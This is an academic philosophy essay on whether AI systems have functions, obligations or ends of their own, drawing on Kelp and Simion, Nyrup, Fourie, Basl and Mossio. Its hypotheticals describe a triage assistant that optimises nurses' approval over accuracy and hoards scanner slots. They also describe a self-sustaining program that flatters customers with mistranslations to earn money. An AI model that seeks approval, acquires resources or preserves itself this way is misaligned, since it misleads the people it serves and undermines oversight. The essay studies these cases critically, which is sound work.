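The test works better on trained systems, up to a point. If the training cases resembled the hospital's review, approval and accuracy sometimes disagreed, and the reward followed approval whenever they did. In that case, training selected for approval and not for accuracy. But suppose the nurses approved a ranking exactly when it matched how ill the patients looked. "Win approval" and "put the ill-looking first" would then have earned the same reward in every training case, just as catching flies and catching specks fed the same frogs. If new nurses judge by test results and the assistant still ranks by appearance, it malfunctions on the first description and works properly on the second.

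A language model's first stage of training raises a similar difficulty about truth. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that training can give language models functions directed at the world. A teleosemantic theory requires such functions for a model to talk about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model may acquire them from a user's prompt. Such functions are hard to find in the first stage, however, where the model succeeds by predicting text. If a popular falsehood is the most likely continuation, a model that produces it is doing what training favoured. Anyone who calls a false answer a malfunction therefore needs to appeal to the developers' intentions or to something outside the training.

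### Goodwill and betrayal

Four critics responded to the account of trustworthy AI in the journal that published it, and Kelp and Simion (2024) replied to all of them in *Trustworthy AI*. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, defends the traditional view that trustworthiness requires goodwill. Something can betray us only if we trust it rather than merely rely on it. So if we can properly trust a machine, it seems that a machine can betray us, which sounds wrong. She suggests looking instead at the whole network around a system, including its designers, the companies behind it and legal institutions. On this view, AI is trustworthy when the technology is reliable and the people and organisations involved are trustworthy.

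In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst defines virtues broadly as excellent dispositions. Some philosophers think a disposition is excellent if it reliably produces good results, while others think good motivation must guide it. Ohlhorst doubts that many existing AI systems could have virtues that depend on motivation, but reliability is much easier to build and measure. The functional account requires only that a system reliably meet a standard. Song still requires good motivation, but from the people around the machine.

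Kelp and Simion doubt that machines cannot betray us. They borrow Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work. You may predict that he will bring them today and be disappointed if he doesn't, but he doesn't owe you any, so you cannot complain of betrayal. Trust may therefore differ from reliance because it involves an expectation justified by a norm, and the functions of AI systems supply norms. They add that we say all the time that we trust our cars, which would be a mistake if machines could not betray us. They also argue, against the network view, that an institution can treat a group unjustly even though everyone in it means well and all its equipment is reliable.

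The objection about unjust institutions is good, but the account of betrayal is less persuasive. If a new washing machine floods the kitchen, its owner has a justified complaint, because washing machines ought not to do this. But she will take the complaint to the shop or the manufacturer. A norm can entitle us to expect something of a machine without the machine owing us anything, and Song is right that it is the people behind the machine who might have betrayed us.

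### Why a function should oblige anything

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, questions whether having a function creates an obligation. Suppose a bioengineer creates a human being and sets her mind on spending her whole life navigating vehicles. Her maker intended her to navigate, and she survives because she is good at it, but it does not follow that she is obliged to navigate. Choi thinks the same is true of the software in a satellite navigation device.

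In their reply, Kelp and Simion say that functions create only qualified requirements. A navigation device ought to fulfil its function when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. A device that nobody installs is not in normal conditions, and one in a car that nobody drives is not functioning at all, so neither breaches any obligation. This clarification is sensible, but it does not deal with the example of the bioengineered woman. If she is sitting in the passenger seat of a moving car with a map in her hands, conditions are normal, but she may still decline to read it.

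Choi considers several ways to repair the account. One is that the device has a positive attitude to navigating well, but this would show only that navigating is rational for the device, not that it is obligatory. Another is that a robot must protect its own existence, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and must function well to do so. This does not explain why it must protect its existence, and a robot that would survive whether or not it functioned would have no obligation to do anything. A virtue ethicist might say that the device flourishes by exercising its core capacity, but Simion and Kelp cannot, because they reject accounts of trustworthiness that require machines to have virtues.

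Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks Simion and Kelp can say that an AI system has obligations without giving it anything like a human mind, just as we readily say that a heart should pump blood. He is probably right, but a heart does not have a *reason* to pump. If a machine's obligations are like a heart's, they are standards that classify its performance and do not yet have authority for it. The bioengineered woman is a useful case because she can have reasons, and we can see that her function is not one of them. It is a further question whether ends that others impose on a system could ever become its own. People deciding whether to trust a system don't have to answer that question, since they mainly need to know how well the system meets the standard.

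Choi also argues that obligations are not all that matters to trust. A device that navigates well without being obliged to seems at least as trustworthy as one that is obliged to, and a future general-purpose system might acquire beneficial abilities that are not among the functions set by its design or history. Kelp and Simion answer that most theories of supererogation, or doing good beyond one's duty, recognise some obligation in such cases, though perhaps one that nobody should enforce. They say that truly optional extras make no difference to trust, so a nursery that gives the children a sticker every week may be nicer than its rival but is no more trustworthy.

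That seems right about nurseries. But on their own account a machine's obligations come from its functions, so they cannot fill the gap with an obligation drawn from the ethics of generosity. The gap matters for general-purpose systems. The first person who used a language model to understand a tenancy agreement probably relied on an ability that no developer had specifically intended and that had not yet kept any model in existence. If we say that the model's design function is to help with whatever people ask, it is hard to say what would count as working properly.

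### Working well at the wrong thing

Carter raises his own objection about which functions should count. Some functions are *representational*, meaning that the system is supposed to get something right about the world. A program that predicts from the appearance of a bladder tumour whether the cancer will spread has such a function, because people keep using it for its accuracy. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode has the practical function of writing code that solves problems. In 2023, Carter classed ChatGPT's function as practical too, because its training favoured fluency over accuracy where the two conflicted. YouTube's video recommender has the function of keeping people watching.

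If practical functions create the obligations that matter for trust, then the recommender is maximally trustworthy if it is maximally disposed to keep people watching, even by promoting conspiracy theories. If only representational functions create them, AlphaCode is no more trustworthy than the recommender, although it seems a good candidate for trust. Carter finds both results unacceptable.

Kelp and Simion let practical functions count, so they accept that the recommender may be entirely trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss ordered. He is a trustworthy gang member, even though his conduct is appalling.

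This applies Geach's point about "good", that the noun sets the standard, to "trustworthy". Ohlhorst similarly separates moral virtues from practical ones. A practical virtue is a disposition to fulfil some purpose excellently, such as the sharpness of a knife, and the purpose need not be good. A purely functional standard is therefore undemanding, which makes it both attractive and problematic.

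### Functions that work against the user

Rune Nyrup objects that the functional account draws on simple cases in which a tool serves the person who relies on it. People kept making knives because cutting helped those who used them, so someone who relies on a properly functioning knife generally benefits. Many digital systems stay in use because they benefit someone other than the user. A platform keeps a recommender that holds viewers' attention or sells them goods, and the recommender may do this by encouraging compulsive use, exploiting anger, or leading people towards more extreme material. The designers' intentions and the recommender's history both give it the same function, so none of this counts as a malfunction.

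His other main example is a credit-scoring system that is accurate on average but inaccurate for a minority. Suppose that 9,500 of a bank's 10,000 applicants belong to a majority group, and that the finances of the other 500 follow a different pattern. The bank is choosing between two models:

| | Correct for majority | Correct for minority | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8,740 of 9,500 | 300 of 500 | 9,040 of 10,000 |
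| Model B | 8,550 of 9,500 | 425 of 500 | 8,975 of 10,000 |

A bank that cares only about overall accuracy will choose Model A, although it misjudges 200 of the minority applicants and Model B would misjudge 75. This can happen even when the data are sound and representative. If such models stay in use because they are accurate overall, Model A fulfils its function better than Model B, but a minority applicant has good reason not to trust it.

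Defenders of the functional account might reply that avoiding such harms is one of a system's functions, but only some designers intend their systems to avoid them. Nyrup also points out that designers' good intentions can make a system count as less trustworthy. Suppose the designers of one recommender meant it to hold attention and reduce polarisation, while the designers of another meant it only to hold attention. If the first reduces polarisation only slightly, it falls short of one of its functions, while the second fulfils its single function completely. The second then counts as more trustworthy, which is surely the wrong result.

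An appeal to history does no better. Nyrup doubts the evidence shows that unbiased systems survive partly because people are more willing to accept them. He thinks this explanation would be circular anyway, because it would explain which systems deserve trust by citing the features that lead people to trust them. A type of system might even survive because it falsely convinces people that it is unbiased.

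The gang member example leaves the difficulty in place. Calling him trustworthy describes what his boss can count on, which is no comfort to the shopkeeper whose door he knocks on. Similarly, the recommender's ability to keep people watching matters mostly to the platform and its advertisers. A viewer wants to know whether its suggestions are a reliable guide to what is worth her time. Kelp and Simion can correctly reply that providing such a guide was never the system's function. They can also say that moral norms govern how people use such systems, so the harm the recommender does is a reason to modify it or stop using it. But they deny that these norms affect how trustworthy the recommender is.

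This division may be enough for a recommender, but it fits less well when a machine takes over a job that already has standards. We expect a system that diagnoses patients to meet at least some of the standards of diagnosis, which existed before anyone designed the system.

### The norms that should govern a role

Nyrup proposes instead that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that *should* govern its role in a social practice, taking into account how its presence changes that practice. A role is a position in a practice, with norms for whoever fills it. Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, Nyrup understands practices as learned patterns of behaviour that let people coordinate and hold each other accountable through shared meanings. For example, telling a patient that a biopsy is positive counts as a diagnosis only when the right sort of person does it in the right setting,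 and it then entitles the patient to certain kinds of help. A system takes part in a practice if it does something that plays the same part as a meaningful action in that practice, or contributes to what the human participants do. It doesn't need to be conscious or morally responsible.

On Nyrup's view, a diagnostic program does not simply inherit the duties of the doctor it replaces. Part of the purpose of a diagnosis is to help patients give informed consent and plan their lives, so someone has to be able to explain it. If the doctors understand the case, the program need not explain anything. But if they rely on the program so much that they lose this understanding, the program is obliged to provide explanations. A change in the doctors' habits can therefore create this obligation even if the program's code, its makers' intentions and its history stay the same. Simion and Kelp, by contrast,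 excuse many diagnostic programs from explaining themselves to patients.

The role account handles the triage assistant well. Triage exists to treat the most urgent cases first, and the norms that serve this purpose require whoever does the ranking to rank by urgency. The nurses' approval matters only as a sign of whether the ranking is right. So the assistant made 100 errors rather than 40, and it would have made 100 even if its makers had secretly cared only about pleasing the nurses.

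Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender is as much a problem for this account as for theirs. If the social function of the practice is to recommend watchable videos, then a recommender meets its obligations by doing that perfectly. Nyrup had seen that practices can have unjust ends, and suggested that we might define a social practice as one that benefits everyone or lets people hold each other appropriately accountable. But then the activity around the recommender may not be a social practice, in which case the recommender has no role that it could fail to fulfil.

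Kelp and Simion also consider the view that moral norms apply to machines because machines fill humanlike roles in social practices, but they think it applies moral norms too widely. Industrial robots have replaced people on production lines, and it seems implausible that this makes the robots subject to moral norms.

The reply about the definition succeeds, since we cannot criticise a bad practice by refusing to call it a practice. The reply about robots is weaker. A welding robot ought to stop when someone walks into its path, just as a human welder ought to. If a duty requires someone who can understand it, we can sensibly say that the moral duty belongs to the people who run the factory, but the standard for the robot's conduct is the same either way.

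### What a good assistant does

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that each AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means living up to the ideal of a good assistant. They offer these standards as an alternative to satisfying human preferences, which researchers often treat as the way to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Preferences change, can be incomplete, and are sometimes objectionable.

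Tan and colleagues argue that developers already work this way, whatever developers call it. People who rate a model's answers in training are usually judging how well the answers follow instructions, or how truthful or harmless they are, rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. Tan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, much as Geach might have done, and treat the ratings as evidence about a standard, not as the standard itself. On this view, the nurses' approvals were meant to teach the assistant what good triage is, and their approvals of the 80 wrong rankings were misleading evidence. This avoids the conclusion that training made approval the assistant's standard. But it does so by interpreting the training in terms of what the developers were trying to achieve, and so it relies on something like a design function.

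Tan and colleagues suggest some of what the ideal of a good assistant involves. A good assistant does not assume that it knows what its user wants, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When she must choose between options that are hard to compare, it helps her choose without pretending to know which is best. It respects her deeper values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and it leaves her room to change them and does not manipulate her. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade her if she is angry and wants to hurt someone, and it might refuse a direct request for harm.

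Tan and colleagues think that the people a system affects should negotiate its standards, rather than philosophers or developers settling the details alone. Counting raters' votes is a poor substitute for this negotiation. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their majority verdicts will probably cause harm. Tan and colleagues suggest it may be better to give priority to the judgments of those most at risk. Similarly, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but there is a case for letting the copyright holders veto this. Where the people affected have not reached an agreement, developers could use standards that those people would agree to, or that nobody could reasonably reject.

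This gives the recommender's critics more grounds for objection. Viewers could reasonably reject a standard based only on whether the system keeps them watching, and the bank's minority applicants could object to a measure that is barely affected by errors about them. In the hospital, the patients have more at stake in the rankings than the nurses do, but only the nurses' judgments were used in training.

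### Whether a role account is still functional

This account depends on what it means to say that certain norms *should* govern a role. In Nyrup's initial version, they are roughly the norms that would best allow the practice to achieve its overall social function. The standard still comes from a function, but the function belongs to the practice instead of the machine. The account therefore has the same trouble with the recommender as its rival, because a practice can be very good at achieving something harmful.

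Nyrup accepts that his account will need more substantive moral commitments, and Tan and colleagues appeal to fair agreement. Either addition lets us criticise the practice, but then the function no longer explains the whole standard. A nurse's duty to keep her patients' secrets, for example, has a functional explanation, since patients who expect confidentiality tell nurses more and so get better care. But a nurse ought not to sell an unconscious patient's records to a newspaper even if no one would ever find out where they came from and patients would go on confiding in nurses as before.

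The nurse wronged the patient by selling the records, because the patient had a claim to privacy that nurses did not invent. Her role explains why she had access to the records and was responsible for protecting them, but not why the patient had that claim. A defender of the functional explanation may say that nursing needs a rule against selling records that makes no exception for undetected sales. Perhaps it does, but breaking such a rule is hardly the main thing wrong with what she did.

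A role can also include conflicting ends. In *Virtue in the Machine*, Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025) propose judging an AI system's excellence by its purpose and its role in society. An AI tutor might do well on both counts by mentoring students and promoting learning, though they note that someone could still use it to spread propaganda or help students cheat. They think this approach is inadequate for designing systems in areas that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as border control. People expect a border system both to protect the local community and to treat asylum seekers fairly. Closing a border may be prudent when opening it would be compassionate, and since a machine cannot deliberate about its ultimate ends as people can, somebody has to set them in advance.

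Gounaris and colleagues nevertheless think that criteria of excellence can probably be used to evaluate such a system once it is running. But if designers cannot work out from the idea of an excellent border system how to balance security against asylum, it is hard to see how an inspector could use that idea to judge whether the designers got the balance right. The inspector needs a view about what borders are for and what a state owes to strangers, and people who disagree about these things will disagree about the system too.

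A functionalist could avoid all this by dropping the word "should". The norms of a role would then be whichever norms people enforce, as the rules of etiquette are in Woods's account. That would keep morality out of the explanation, but it would let the people in each practice set their own standard. If every hospital came to judge triage assistants by whether the nurses liked their rankings, pleasing the nurses would be the assistant's role, and the 80 patients' cases would contain no errors by that standard. A doctor who objected would have to say that the role ought to be different, and her first reason would probably concern the patients.

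## Whether an artefact can have ends of its own

A bed is for sleeping on, but nothing in the wood tends towards being slept on. In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle uses the bed to distinguish things that exist by nature from things that exist by craft. An oak or a deer has within itself a source of its characteristic changes and of its staying the same. A bed, considered as a bed, has no such source, and it burns or rots because it is wood. Aristotle reports the sophist Antiphon's idea that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed.

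Machines that run by themselves are harder to classify. Aristotle notes that a doctor may cure herself, so that the cure comes from inside the patient. But being a patient isn't what gives her medical skill, and most patients need someone else to treat them. An inner source of change therefore makes a thing natural only if the thing has that source because of what it is. The triage assistant produces its rankings from numbers stored inside it, but it has those numbers because developers ran a training procedure. If they later let it write its own training exercises, it might still only be like the doctor who treats herself.

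Whether an artefact can have ends of its own matters to standards because it affects whether the artefact can set aside its maker's purpose. The bioengineered woman whose maker meant her to spend her life navigating can do so, because she can have ends of her own. If a machine has only the ends that people give it, it has no ends of its own to pursue instead.

### Imposed ends and what follows from them

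Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, groups advanced AI systems with the bed. On his view, their ends are *imposed*, meaning that makers or users give them those ends through design, training and deployment. Fourie grants that such systems may have complicated internal dynamics and even modify themselves, but he thinks they do so within the imposed constraints. He also points out that these systems have layers, and that people may impose a different end at each one. Chips are the material for a computer, which runs a trained model, which becomes part of a service that a hospital buys.

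Fourie wants to explain *instrumental goals*, which are sub-goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, that would help with many different final goals. Researchers worry that capable systems will pursue them whatever task we set. He explains them using Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, which is what must be the case for a certain end to be achieved. Bricks have no tendency to become houses, but if there is to be a house, there must be bricks or something like them. Likewise, a surface for sleeping on must be stable and roughly level.

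Suppose the hospital lets its triage assistant book scans. The assistant still earns reward when the nurses approve of its rankings, and they approve more often when a scan supports the ranking. The hospital has one busy scanner. After further training, the assistant starts each morning by reserving several slots before any patient has arrived. No designer intended this, and it annoys the doctors, because many of the slots go unused. Fourie's explanation would run as follows:

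1. Training imposes the end of winning approval over a whole day of rankings.
2. With one busy scanner, winning approval later in the day requires reserving slots in advance.
3. So if the assistant is to achieve the imposed end, it must reserve slots in advance.

On this explanation the assistant is not malfunctioning. The designers imposed an end without seeing what it would require in that hospital. Fourie distinguishes such cases from accidents, as when a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. If the assistant reserved extra slots only on Tuesdays because of a quirk in how the hospital's records label the day, the imposed end would not explain the extra reservations.

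The word "necessity" is often too strong here. A bed must stay up to be any use for sleeping on, but the assistant might win just as much approval without reserving slots, by asking the nurses to keep one emergency slot free. Reserving slots may just be the most convenient means. Still, Fourie's analysis shows how a sub-goal gets its standard. A reservation goes well or badly only to the extent that it serves the imposed end, just as a wobble is a fault in a bed only because it disturbs the sleeper.

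If the assistant is moved to a hospital with ten idle scanners, where nurses pay no attention to scans, it still reserves slots every morning. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. The reservations no longer serve the imposed end, so the assistant may seem to have acquired an end of its own.

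Reserving slots is not one of the assistant's own ends just because nobody gave it that purpose. Nobody gives a bed its squeak, and squeaking is not one of the bed's ends. If the assistant one day reserved no slots, the doctors would be pleased and the patients would be no worse off. To say that the assistant had still failed at something, we would need to find something the reservations did for the assistant itself.

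### A good of its own

Philosophers who ask whether anything can be good for a machine mostly want to know how we should treat machines, but their answers also bear on where standards come from. Whether something is a good corkscrew is a different question from whether anything is good *for* the corkscrew. The corkscrew has a stake in meeting its standard only if something can be good for it.

Moosavi assumes that traditional artefacts have no good of their own, and argues that the same is true of intelligent machines. She finds no reason to believe that machine learning, or any future advance in it, brings a machine closer to having a good of its own, even though learning lets a system improve its own performance and traditional artefacts cannot do this. She does not claim that a machine could never have a good of its own, only that becoming more intelligent does not bring it closer to having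 one.

The scanner case supports her. Training adjusted numbers in the assistant to raise a score that developers had chosen, which produced its habit of reserving slots. This made the assistant better at winning approval without giving it any stake in approval. If a technician removes the habit overnight, the assistant will do worse by one measure and perhaps better by another, and there seems to be no further question about whether the technician has harmed it. Intelligence also seems to be the wrong thing to examine. Water is good for oaks even though they have no intelligence, and a chess program may beat every human player without benefiting from winning.

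Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, gives reason to question the assumption about traditional artefacts. He first considers *psychological interests*, which he thinks require attitudes. A creature that could see colours but had no response to them would have no interest in seeing red rather than green. Even the sensations we call painful would not harm a creature that could not mind them. He found no evidence that the machines of 2014 had attitudes. But to give machines the best case, he also assumes that some things can be good for a being whatever its attitudes.

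Many environmental ethicists hold a view of this kind about plants, which they believe have interests because they are organised towards ends. Basl calls these *teleo interests* and argues that if organisms have interests based on their functions, artefacts do too. This is easiest to see with etiological functions. Oaks have roots because the roots of earlier oaks took up water, and the assistant reserves free scanner slots because doing so earned reward. If the oak's history is enough to make water good for it, the assistant's history seems enough to make free scanner slots good for the assistant. A doctor who cancelled the reservations would then be setting back one of the assistant's interests, and by the same reasoning a corkscrew would have an interest in staying sharp.

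Basl thinks we can ignore the teleo interests of current machines in practice. Many readers will find it absurd that a corkscrew has such interests, and will conclude that a history of selection cannot be what makes water good for an oak. They then need to identify a difference between the two that explains why only the oak has interests.

A natural answer is that the corkscrew's ends derive from ours, which could mean two things. The first is that people are the reason it has those ends. Maize shows that this is not enough to make the ends ours alone. Farmers bred maize over thousands of years to keep its kernels on the cob, which makes it easy to harvest but leaves it almost unable to sow itself. We are the reason it grows this way, but a drought is still bad for the maize as well as for the farmer. The second is that, for a corkscrew, doing well is just being useful to someone. That seems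 true of corkscrews and false of maize because of what the two things are like now, regardless of who made them.

Moosavi and Basl therefore disagree more about whether a simple artefact like a corkscrew can have interests than about what learning adds. If Basl's argument works, even a machine that never learns has teleo interests. Moosavi's argument, if it works, shows that a machine can learn a great deal and still have no good of its own. Neither argument gives us reason to think that the scanner habit created an interest where none was possible before.

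### Norms from self-maintenance

A third approach starts from how a thing keeps itself in existence. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object that etiological theories make a trait's function depend entirely on its history, so calling a trait functional tells us nothing about what it now does for the organism. They want a theory on which a function both explains why a trait exists and describes what it contributes now.

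Mossio and colleagues begin with a candle flame. Its heat vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, and sets up a current that draws in oxygen, so the flame maintains the burning that produces it. They call this circular dependence *organisational closure*, and believe that norms arise from it. Such a system must behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist, so what it does has an "intrinsic relevance for the system itself", without a designer or observer having to supply the goal.

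The flame has no organs, however, because everything in it contributes to the same single pattern. A living cell makes a membrane, which keeps the chemicals inside at the right concentrations, and it also maintains DNA, which serves as a template for proteins. Mossio and colleagues therefore say that a trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system;
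- that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait;
- the system produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. It circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body builds and feeds the heart, and the lungs and kidneys do other jobs. The conditions also explain the difference between maize and corkscrews. A maize plant's leaves feed the roots that supply the leaves with water, but pulling corks doesn't help keep a corkscrew intact.

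The "must" in this account is Aristotle's hypothetical necessity again, with continued existence as the end. The system must do certain things if it is to go on existing. It does not clearly follow that the system *ought* to go on existing. A candle flame that goes out in a draught has not failed at anything, although Mossio and colleagues count closure as a source of norms even in such simple systems. They could exclude flames by saying that only systems with differentiated parts have norms, but then closure would not be what creates the norm, and we would want to know why having several parts matters.

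The account also differs from Foot's theory, on which the slow deer that survives by camouflage is still defective. Mossio and colleagues allow that an organism can sometimes compensate for a broken part by switching to a way of maintaining itself that doesn't need that part. Judged by how the camouflaged deer now keeps itself alive, its legs may not be defective. This could be an advantage in applying the account to machines, since we need not first decide what kind of life a machine's kind leads. But the account also makes it hard to call anything defective as long as it manages to cope.

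A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so its sting does not maintain the bee. If the sting has a function on this account, the self-maintaining system must be the hive. Considering a larger system also helps with the triage assistant. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, but we can apply their conditions to it. The assistant's reservations do not repair it or supply it with power, but they do please the nurses. As long as the nurses are pleased, the hospital pays the developers, who keep the servers running, so the assistant may maintain itself indirectly through the hospital's payments.

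In this story, it is the company that maintains itself. It produces the assistant, the assistant brings in money, and the engineers and sales staff contribute in other ways. The assistant has a function in the company much as the sting has one in the hive, and the norm it serves is the company's survival. A dairy cow also brings in the money that pays for her hay, but she digests the hay herself, and her body uses it to replace its worn-out cells.

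### Language models by this measure

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use criteria of this kind to ask whether language models are autonomous agents. They draw on *embodied* theories of mind, which explain thinking and acting through the activity of a living body in its surroundings. On their account, an agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and continuing source of its interaction with its environment. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

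Ranking a thousand patients does not change the numbers inside the triage assistant, so its activity has no effect on it. Training is different, because what the model does then affects what it becomes. But even in training, its answers never supply what it needs to keep running, and if it earns little reward, developers adjust or replace it. As for the third condition, a language model responds only when given text, though developers can build programs that call a model repeatedly and let it act on the results. Such a program looks more like the source of its own interactions, even if somebody else had to start it.

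Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as "a library-that-talks", which can take part in tasks that have a purpose without having purposes itself. The purpose comes from the person talking to it. They do not dismiss such systems as trivial. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, its answer is wrong by the standards of the patient's own inquiry. Those are good standards, and the doctors who review the conversation can apply them without deciding whether the chatbot was pursuing anything.

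On these accounts, whether language models have ends of their own depends on how people build and run them, not simply on their being made of silicon. A translation program whose owner has died might, for example, sell its work online, rent its servers with the earnings, restore damaged files from its own copies, and rewrite parts of its code when they stop working. Selling, paying and repairing would contribute to its survival in different ways, and the program would keep all three going. It would still depend on the people who run power stations, but organisms also depend on others, as a tapeworm does on its host's digestion.

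This program plausibly meets the three conditions for functions. A reader might object that Mossio and colleagues were describing physical and chemical processes that have to keep running, whereas a stored program can sit on a disk for ten years and then start again. But seeds and frozen embryos can also lie dormant and later resume development, so the ability to pause does not seem to disqualify the program.

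When the hospital's assistant acquires resources by making reservations, it serves an end that other people imposed. The ownerless program earns money to keep itself running, and if its income stops, there is a standard by which things have gone badly even if the loss matters to no one else. If this counts as having an end of its own, though, the end is survival. Accurate translation serves that end only in so far as customers pay for accuracy. If they pay more for flattering mistranslations of their reviews, the program does well by its own standard when it produces them.

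### Growing organisms instead of designing them

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) hopes for artificial agents with a nature and values of their own, partly because they might help us notice which of our beliefs merely reflect our being human. He thinks the usual methods of building AI cannot produce such agents. Even when a system learns solutions that surprise its designers, the designers have set its measure of success, and he regards their actions as the source of what it does. His alternative is *artificial life*, in which researchers simulate populations of digital organisms that reproduce and evolve.

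One platform for this is Avida, where each organism has a genome, a list of instructions that it carries out in order. An organism may feed, compete, cooperate or reproduce, and its offspring inherit its instructions with occasional random changes. In one experiment, organisms evolved the ability to compute EQU, a logical function that checks whether two inputs match. This ability evolved from simpler ones that made the organisms less competitive until the last piece was in place. In another experiment, Clune and colleagues added a possible mutation that led an organism to help its close relatives to its own disadvantage. Organisms that helped relatives did better than those that lacked this ability and those that helped everyone.

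Gudmunsen does not think these organisms are independent enough, because the experimenters chose the problems and the available mutations. He proposes a simulated world with changing temperatures, land and sea, and many ways to survive, so that no strategy remains the best for long. Its physics would be detailed down to about the level of cells, so that bodies no programmer had listed could evolve. Researchers would generate the worlds at random and would not select those most likely to produce brains, since that would reintroduce the designer's influence. This would require enormous computing power.

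Gudmunsen does not discuss whether such organisms would have a life form in Thompson's sense, but we can easily imagine a naturalist's description of one, such as "the shore-crawler feeds in warm water and divides in cold," and its traits could play a part in its life. Why the researchers created it would not matter, just as it did not matter in Thompson's example that a god wanted pink fur on the riverbank. Avida's researchers wanted to learn about evolution, but an organism that computes EQU gains extra running time, much as a bobcat that hunts gains food.

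The designers' definitions are a more serious problem than their motives. A programmer wrote the rule in Avida that determines when an organism has reproduced, and another that removes it when it runs out of energy. These facts hold because someone thought of them, which makes Avida's organisms more like techniques for baking bread than like bobcats. In Gudmunsen's richer world, nobody would have defined reproduction. Observers would see one bundle of simulated cells become two and would have to work out, as a biologist does, whether it had reproduced or merely broken apart. His proposal therefore brings artificial organisms closer to having life forms, although his own reason for it is to ensure that the designers are not the source of the organisms' actions.

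Someone could still deny that simulated organisms are alive. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated metabolism may not sustain anything either. Mossio and colleagues tie functions to a particular physical and chemical organisation, so they could reasonably say that the computer's engineers do all the real maintenance. Thompson's followers have less reason to deny that simulated organisms are alive, because Thompson rejects defining life by a list of physical features.

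### Whether their virtues would resemble ours

If these organisms had life forms and could reason about what to do, their virtues would be whatever made them good members of their kind. Gudmunsen expects evolution to lead them towards cooperation in almost any complex world. He points to the variety of animals that cooperate on Earth and to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

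Game theory gives his argument less support than it needs. Suppose two organisms meet, and each can help or cheat. If both help, each gains 3 units of energy, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the helper gets nothing. In a single meeting, cheating yields more energy whatever the other organism does. Now suppose the pair meets again with probability *p* after each meeting, and a helper goes on helping only until its partner cheats. Two such helpers can each expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*). A cheat that meets a helper gains 5 the first time and 1 each time after, so it can expect 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Helping yields more only when *p* is greater than one half. At *p* = 0.75 the totals are 12 for helping and 8 for cheating, but at *p* = 0.25 they are 4 and about 5.3.

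Whether evolution favours cooperation therefore depends on the world organisms live in. If they roam and seldom meet twice, evolution might favour cheats, however complex the climate and terrain. It can favour helping relatives even without repeated meetings, but that could leave strangers without help. Gudmunsen himself notes that artificial organisms do not evolve to cooperate when one organism's gain is always another's loss.

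Organisms can also cooperate without being capable of justice. Gudmunsen compares bees, which help one another by instinct, with chimpanzees, which have emotions, some grasp of other minds and a rudimentary ability to weigh their own wants against another's. Humans can also put moral rules into words and reason about them. He thinks artificial organisms have a high chance of reaching roughly the chimpanzee's level and a lower chance of reaching ours, since human-like language has evolved only once. On Foot's theory, justice is an excellence of practical reason, so only organisms at the human level could have it or be at fault for lacking it.

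Even at that level, their virtues might be unfamiliar. Hursthouse's four ends for social animals, which include survival and the good of the group, could apply to them but require different traits. Creatures that could read one another's memories would have little need for honesty, because nobody could lie successfully. If they routinely restored their dead from copies, risking one's life for a friend might be only a minor kindness. They would probably still need a way to share scarce food, but it might not be fair by human standards.

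Gudmunsen also suggests using such organisms' moral abilities in the real world. Researchers would extract the parts of an organism that respond to moral reasons, and add a translator that converts real situations into the terms of its simulated environment. He worries that the translator might introduce a bias. But extracting these parts would also change the standard that applies to them, because they used to play a part in an organism's life and would now have a job that people gave them, such as triage in a hospital. If the organisms gave food first to those most likely to return the favour, the extracted parts might put a frail old man at the bottom of the triage list. They would then make a bad triage assistant, even though they were doing just what they did in the organism.

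## Reasons that depend on what an agent is moved to do

Choi's bioengineered woman may decline to read the map even though her maker meant her to navigate. Motivational accounts can easily explain why this need not be a mistake, since they tie her reasons to what moves her. She has a reason to read the map if she wants to reach the coast before dark, but if nothing she cares about depends on where the car goes, she has none, whatever her maker intended.

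Philosophers call these views Humean because David Hume denied that reason alone can produce a motive. The crudest version holds that an agent has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of its desires. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, called this the "sub-Humean model" because Hume's own views were more complex. Williams, Mark Schroeder and Sharon Street have each developed a more careful version.

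### Three versions of the view

Ines is a nurse near the end of a night shift. One of her patients is quiet and looks well, but a blood test shows that his haemoglobin has fallen since the evening, which may mean he is bleeding internally. Ines wants her patients to recover, and she also wants to go home. We can ask whether the test result gives her a reason to examine him according to each version of the view.

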